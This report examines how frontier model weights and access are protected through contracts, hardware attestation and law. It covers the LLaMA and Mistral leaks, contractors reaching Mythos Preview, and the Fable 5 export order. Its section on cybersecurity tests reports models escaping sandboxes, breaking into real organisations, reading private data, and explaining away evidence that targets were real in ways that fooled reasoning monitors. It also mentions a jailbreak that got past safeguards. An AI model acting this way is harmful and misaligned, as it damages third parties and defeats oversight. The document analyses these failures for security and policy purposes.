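| Notice of breaches | Obliges the outsider to report a breach within a set time | The outsider doesn't notice the breach |
| Termination | Lets the holder end access and demand the deletion of copies | The outsider keeps a copy |

Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, allow only educational use and let the company end access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. Anthropic can enforce this without the school's help because the school has no copy of the weights.

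A contract binds only the parties to it, so when an AI company hires a vendor that uses contractors, the vendor has to write the same duties into its own contracts with them. The AI company may never learn the contractors' names, and it depends on the vendor to check who they are.

The duty to report a breach matters because attackers target outsiders too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

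Contracts can also restrict what an outsider publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A holder may have good reason to keep an unfixed weakness secret, but the same clause would let the holder suppress a report that it had broken its own rules.

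### Why damages come too late

If someone breaks a contract, a court can order them to pay damages, which are meant to put the other party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. No payment can do that once a model's weights are public, because the copies remain.

The person responsible may also be unable to pay. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, far more than a single employee of a vendor has. Any damages would go to the AI company, and the victims of a misused model usually have no claim under a contract they didn't sign. The company also can't enforce the contract against people who download the model file, because they didn't sign it either.

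Even a holder that acts within hours can be too late, and a court order would take far longer. Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere.

The prospect of damages is more useful for preventing a breach than for remedying one. A large vendor that could lose its main customer and face a heavy claim has a reason to train and supervise its staff, but someone who leaks a file anonymously and expects never to be caught has much less to fear.

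### How LLaMA and a Mistral model became public

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved requests case by case. Approved researchers could download the weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan about a week later.

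The person who posted LLaMA used the name "llamanon", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). The name doesn't show whether the leaker was an approved researcher or had got the files from one. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique code for tracing leaks, but that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. If the code was there, Meta may have been able to identify whose copy was leaked, but not to get it back.

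Meta then turned to copyright law, which also applies to people who never accepted the licence. Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. The notice had no effect on copies people had saved on their own computers.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta in a letter that it should have known the model would spread (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an interface instead.

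The main weakness was that Meta relied on a rule with no technical barrier behind it, and somebody broke the rule. Every recipient had a complete copy of the model, so the arrangement could work only if all of them were careful and honest. Any one of them could publish the model, which exposed Meta to the unilateralist's curse.

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat, he blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch didn't name the employee or the customer, so the attribution rests on his word.

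The leaked file was a compressed copy, with each weight stored less precisely, but it still came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file's source but can't stop anyone from using it.

An individual failed to protect the model, though Mistral hadn't guarded it very closely. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly". He didn't demand the upload's removal, and commented under it that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral was free to let the matter go, and would have been even if the model had been dangerous.

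### Why these leaks don't count as thefts

Meta and Mistral therefore both lost control of weights before 2025. They had given the weights to outsiders, and somebody passed them on against the companies' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025, which is consistent with these leaks if theft means taking weights from a holder that never handed them over. The report mentions "theft or leakage" as separate ways for closed weights to get out.

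The two kinds of loss require different defences but lead to the same harm. Better security on Meta's own servers would not have prevented the LLaMA leak. A count of how often weights escape should include both kinds, which raises the public total from zero to at least two.

### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company was investigating unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had found no sign of a breach in its own systems.

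Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that a group gained access using the job permissions of a worker at a contractor. The group also used information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. It reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would therefore have had nothing to block, and Anthropic could have caught the group only by noticing who was using the model.

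Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same case. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

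The rule limiting the contractors to assigned work depended on their good faith, and they broke it. The system was also misconfigured, because people hired for a narrow task should not have been able to reach a key that gave much wider access. The contract did not help reveal the problem, since the people who knew about it did not want to report it.

The outcome was still far better than with LLaMA. Anthropic could end the access within 90 minutes because the weights had never left its control. Zvi thinks biological misuse is unlikely in this case and would worry more about distillation, because a competitor can still use a model's answers after the access ends.

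### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026 affected far more people. It occurred on the company's feedback platforms, where contractors help train models by conversing with them and judging their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

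The rule was sound, but a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking for contractors, along with the logging, so nothing flagged the conversations for review. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

With the classifiers off, the main remaining protection was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic had left to the vendors. The company later found that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. Without knowing it, Anthropic was relying on 50,000 people to be careful. At a hypothetical rate of one serious lapse per thousand people per year, a group that size would have about 46 lapses in eleven months.

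Anthropic later checked for misuse by having a model read every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

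This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but much less so about the exercises. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, where their questions would have looked like part of the work. If one of the 378 flagged exercise transcripts had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also thinks that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist.

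### A test environment with an open connection

Testers need models with reduced safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. The safety of such a test depends on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations from test environments built by Irregular, an outside partner.

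The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online and found six that involved break-ins, four of them against the same organisation.

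In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Mythos 5 then used information from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the breaches. A clause requiring Irregular to report breaches would not have helped, because Irregular didn't know about them either.

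A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the test software kept it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then found a way out to the internet, broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic's first search had missed this case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

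The intended rule, that the test should have no internet connection, would have been enough. But the configuration allowed one, and people at both companies failed to check. Nobody noticed the error for about six months, which suggests that neither company had a firm duty to verify the connection before each run.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic (2026) revised that view in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That reasoning doesn't apply to a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

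### Hardware that enforces the contract

Some customers, including governments, want to run a model on machines they control. The AI company then has to send them the weights, as Meta and Mistral did. The company can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to an approved machine running an approved program.

This relies on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a chip about what hardware and software is running. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a proposed standard for the whole process, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes an OPAQUE executive, Imran Siddique, as saying that it "protects the model from the customer". The process works as follows:

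1. The model's builder encrypts the weights and lists the programs that may run them. Each program has a measurement, a kind of digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases keys, both sign the list.
2. The customer starts the program inside a sealed part of the hardware and asks the custodian's service for the key.
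3. The service replies with a challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse old evidence.
4. The customer's chip signs a statement that combines the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary encryption key belonging to that program.
5. The service checks the signatures, whether the evidence is fresh and whether the measurement is on the list. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
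6. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

The last step lets the AI company end a customer's access much as it can with a hosted model. A customer whose permission has lapsed still has the file but shouldn't be able to read it.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a simple test in which the service released a key to a program with the approved measurement and refused it to one with a changed measurement. The test used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, with no model or protected hardware. The standard's 91 public test cases also passed, but they check the software's logic, not a chip's security.

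OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. That is better evidence that the method works on real machines, but it comes from the company promoting the standard. A builder would still need to test the machine it planned to use.

Pogorelec points out a more basic limit, which is that the service can't distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind, and a customer that owns the machine has plenty of time alone with it to attempt one. The method should therefore work well against an overzealous employee but less well against a hostile government that hosts the model itself.

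Attestation also shows only that a program is the approved one. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights or a setting that turns off the classifiers, the service will still release the key, and the function or setting will work. Somebody has to review the program before signing the list, and the protection of every copy depends on how careful that review is.

Such a system would probably have prevented the Mistral leak, if the customer needed only to run the model. It would have worked less well for LLaMA, because many researchers wanted to examine and alter the weights. It would not have stopped the contractors who reached Mythos Preview, because they never needed a copy of the weights.

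### What Anthropic now asks of testers

After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It has since resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows.

By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface. Testers keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation. This verification addresses the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, because testers now have to check that other connections are closed instead of assuming somebody else has closed them.

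Before the real test, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because in the January incident and at least two of the others, the model looked elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target.

Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and it should give limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. If someone has left an internet connection open by mistake, a model that was told not to use the internet is still bound by that instruction, but one that was told there is no internet may mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

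Testers must also continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, using a system that alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes out of bounds. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Those that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, in which the model had concluded it was in a simulation, because they accepted its argument.

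Tests that need the internet are an exception. Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. In August it was also developing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards even outside the test environment.

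## What the law requires of AI developers

Anthropic can change the practices it asks its testers to follow, but not the law. How much a law protects a model depends on what it requires developers to do.

### Four kinds of duty

The law may require a developer to publish a security plan describing how it will protect its model weights. The developer chooses the protections, but such laws usually also require it to follow the plan.

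A duty to report a breach applies only after the breach has happened. The report lets officials investigate and warn others, and the duty gives companies an extra reason to prevent breaches.

When the law requires developers to meet a set standard, someone other than the developer decides how much protection is enough. For example, a legislature could require RAND's 262 controls for SL3.

A developer that needs a licence may not train, release or export a model until an official approves. Refusing a licence can prevent harm, whereas a fine can only punish it afterwards, but slow decisions also delay harmless work.

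The table compares seven instruments. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, apply to frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Instrument | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a breach | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan; report | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
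| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a plan; report | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Publish and follow a plan; report; pay for a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Meet a general security standard; report | 5 days for stolen weights, under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
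| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None; early government access is voluntary | None | None | In effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a plan that meets federal minimums; report; audits | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | House bill, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Publish a plan; report; keep up a security program; outside evaluation | Not public | Not public | Private draft |

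The state laws and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of the seven requires a licence, although one Illinois rule resembles a licensing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the statement must include the company's identity, its offices in Illinois, some of its owners and a contact. The rule is a form of registration, because a company can supply these details even if its security is careless.

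### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first with SB 53, which requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the developer must review the framework every year and that the state's attorney general enforces the law. The developer still decides which security measures to adopt.

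New York's law follows the same pattern. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company's plan to cover unauthorized transfer of weights by "internal or external parties", so the company can't leave out its employees. But the law sets no minimum standard. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own plan could not stop the most dangerous insiders, and a plan with that admission would probably satisfy the law. The company may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, which is sensible but makes it harder for the public to judge the plan.

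An early State Senate version of the New York bill was much stricter. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly audits. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that passed in June 2025 treated theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

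Governor Kathy Hochul then pushed to bring the bill close to California's law. She proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, and requiring reports only for incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

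New York added an enforcement office within its financial regulator. Developers pay for it through fees, and it can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office could use those rules to make the law's requirements more specific, but it can't restore duties that the legislature removed.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use this template and the mandatory independent audit as the state's main addition. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, so the audit is useful only if the plan is demanding.

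The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold. A company may care more about the publicity or a court order to comply.

### The European Union's looser but broader standard

The EU AI Act goes beyond disclosure and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection, which is a vague standard. Companies may also sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must list the attackers their security should stop, and the list must include insiders.

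The code requires a company to address insiders in its security goal but does not give it a fixed checklist, so two signatories could reach quite different levels of protection and both argue that theirs was adequate. The European Commission can challenge them and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine approaches to governing frontier AI, concludes that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law. The EU's computing threshold is lower, and it can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. A company in the United States could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations under the three state laws.

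### The executive order of 2 June

In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, the White House considered a mandatory review of powerful models before release, but the order President Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the National Security Agency leads a classified process for deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

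Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section. Ten days later, the government used export law to block foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

Ropes & Gray warns that companies may feel they must join a voluntary program, because those that stay out may look less responsible than their competitors. That pressure might improve testing before release, but it would do little to secure a developer's own model weights, because the order's requirements on insider risk apply to the access that developers give the government.

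### Two proposals for a federal law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the developer's plan meet minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them and would review them every year. The plan has to cover the security of unpublished weights, so this official could require particular controls, such as two approvals before anyone copies the weights. The bill does not specify how strict the minimums must be, so an official who wanted little regulation might write ones that add almost nothing.

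The bill has a second standard for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier, who would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Weighing benefits against risk is an odd test for security, because a very useful model could pass with weaker protection than a less useful one.

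The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could shut the model down, bar particular people or channels of access, or let the developer continue only with specified security measures. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

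Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, would give officials less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company says the bill would also require developers to maintain a "robust security programme", but it hasn't said publicly what that would include.

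Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill would not let the government intervene over a risk to only a few people. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because a judge has to approve each suspension and it covers fewer causes of harm. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, while the FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

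Both proposals would override some state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that most Democrats defend the state rules, while technology groups complain about the cost of following several at once.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law, and the November elections have changed its prospects. Before the elections, Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only less strict state laws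 and would expand incident reporting.

### An employee quietly copies the weights

Suppose that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and that on 1 March 2028 an engineer copies a frontier model's weights to a private disk. The engineer is allowed to work with the weights but not to take them away. Nobody is hurt, and the company discovers the copy on 1 June.

| Instrument | Must the company report the copy? | What else could follow |
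|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | A fine, if the company had not followed its own plan |
| RAISE Act | No | The same |
| Illinois act | No | The same, and the yearly auditor might criticize the company's controls |
| EU code | Yes, within five days | A fine, if security was not adequate |
| June 2026 order | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by 4 June | Fines for late reporting; a very large developer might have to undergo a new assessment |
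| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Evaluators might criticize the company's controls |

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list unauthorized access to model weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, adds the condition "that results in death or bodily injury", which the FRONTIER Act does not have. The amended New York law and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same condition as SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's summary of the signed Illinois act, which mentions "certain" unauthorized access, is consistent with that bill text.

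The condition removes most of a report's value. Suppose that in September somebody uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people. The company would have to report the theft to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to connect it to the attack, but it would have known about the copy since June. A report in June would have given the police three months to look for the disk and other companies time to prepare for an attack. One argument for the condition is that officials could otherwise receive a report every time somebody opened the wrong folder. A law could instead exempt access that the company can show exposed no usable part of the weights.

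Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft bill mirrors language in SB 53. If the draft also copies SB 53's definition of an incident, the company would not have to report the engineer's copy under the draft bill either.

Even the FRONTIER Act would not have helped between March and June, because its 72-hour reporting period begins only when the company learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. If the company reported on 1 July instead of 4 June, it could owe up to $27 million for the 27 days. If it had kept no logs and never noticed the incident, it would owe nothing for failing to report. A reporting duty alone therefore gives a company some reason not to monitor closely, and a standard that requires monitoring would remove that incentive. Even with logs, Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's uploads.

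The AI laws give the company a reason to make copying impossible or to detect it quickly. Theft and trade-secret law, rather than the AI laws, cover the engineer who does the copying, as they did Ding.

Lawmakers have also begun to consider models that escape containment without anyone stealing them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

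### A binding standard or disclosure alone

Supporters of disclosure argue that it lets outsiders check what a company does. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats, said the state's bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Customers, journalists and the company's own staff can compare its published plan with its actions. Disclosure also leaves the choice of measures to the people who know the systems best, who can change a measure that stops working without waiting for a legislature.

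The laws that have passed are disclosure laws. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. A supporter of strict rules might reasonably back a weaker bill if a stronger one would never be signed.

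If a law punishes only broken promises, companies benefit from promising little. A developer can be fined for skipping one of the two approvals it promised for every copy of the weights, but it can probably defend whatever it did if it promised only "appropriate controls". Companies can also change their plans without anyone's consent, though New York requires them to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When Anthropic stopped counting a wider group of insiders among the threats its standard had to address, it called the change minor. Under the New York law, it could have argued that the change was not material and needed no justification.

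A published plan also doesn't reduce the disadvantage Nevo described of paying for strong security when rivals don't. Mother Jones quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who doubts that the risks will be addressed without interventions that "actually change the incentives that companies face".

The best objection to a standard is that it may go out of date. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, thinks it's a mistake to write detailed, fixed rules. It supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets a goal, lets competing verifiers develop ways to test for it, and allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom also wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

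This objection is much weaker for weight security than for a model's behavior, because the controls for SL3 already exist, while nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a new model will misbehave. It would make sense to set a binding minimum for weight security now and rely more on disclosure where methods are still changing. Developers would still have to judge what to do beyond the minimum. New York's legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

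### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The amendment could therefore be a serious problem for a law that makes developers get a licence before publishing an open-weight model, though it is hardly a problem for a law that makes a company guard weights it wants to keep secret.

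The argument that weights are speech builds on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also learn from published weights and share altered versions. But weights come from training rather than from a human author, and nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers as they can read source code. A court might see publishing weights as closer to handing over a machine than to expressing ideas. Even if weights count as speech, the government can sometimes regulate what code does when its reason is unrelated to the ideas in the code.

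In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is prudent, because a court that later decided weights were speech might strike down a regime without those protections, possibly just when the government needed it.

The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time or go to court, and had to prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before a court ruled had to be brief, and the ruling had to come promptly. Later cases added that officials need clear criteria, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. For model weights, the criteria could be measured abilities, such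 as how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and would exclude the developer's politics and the opinions its model expresses.

Both federal proposals would let the government stop a release, though neither would create a licence to publish. Anthropic's draft is closer to *Freedman*, because officials would have to persuade a judge before stopping a release. The FRONTIER Act would require clear written reasons and a hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, but the Secretary would hold that hearing. A provisional order could stand for up to 45 days before a court could review it on ordinary grounds, although developers could argue sooner that the law itself was unconstitutional. Some delay before a judge rules is easier to justify for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, than for a film, but a judge could probably review an order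 in much less than 45 days.

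## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening. The government withdrew the order after 18 days. Because the order had legal force, took effect at once and did not depend on users' good intentions, it shows how a mandatory access restriction works when a government imposes it without warning.

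### From the letter to the withdrawal

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as requiring a licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. US export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order covered an Anthropic engineer on a work visa, but a similar order at Google would not have covered Linwei Ding, who was a permanent resident.

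Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Nextgov reported that the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

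Anthropic's reason explains the shutdown of Fable, which anyone could use, better than the shutdown of Mythos, which only vetted partners had. Those partners, like other employers, could usually find out which of their staff were foreign nationals, though probably not in one evening. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting off access may also have served a political purpose.

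On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to about 100 organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the remaining controls.

### Why the government acted so fast

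In his first letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter gave no details of the evidence. The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

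The two sides described this finding very differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) sets out the case for a fast, sweeping suspension that leaves the technical merits for later. Nobody can recall a working exploit once an attacker has it, so if officials believed that foreign intelligence services could get exploits this way, a long investigation might have been the worse mistake. Commerce acted by letter, which is a quick procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that such a letter does not need formal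 approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

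Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The public has much less evidence for the government's side. Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

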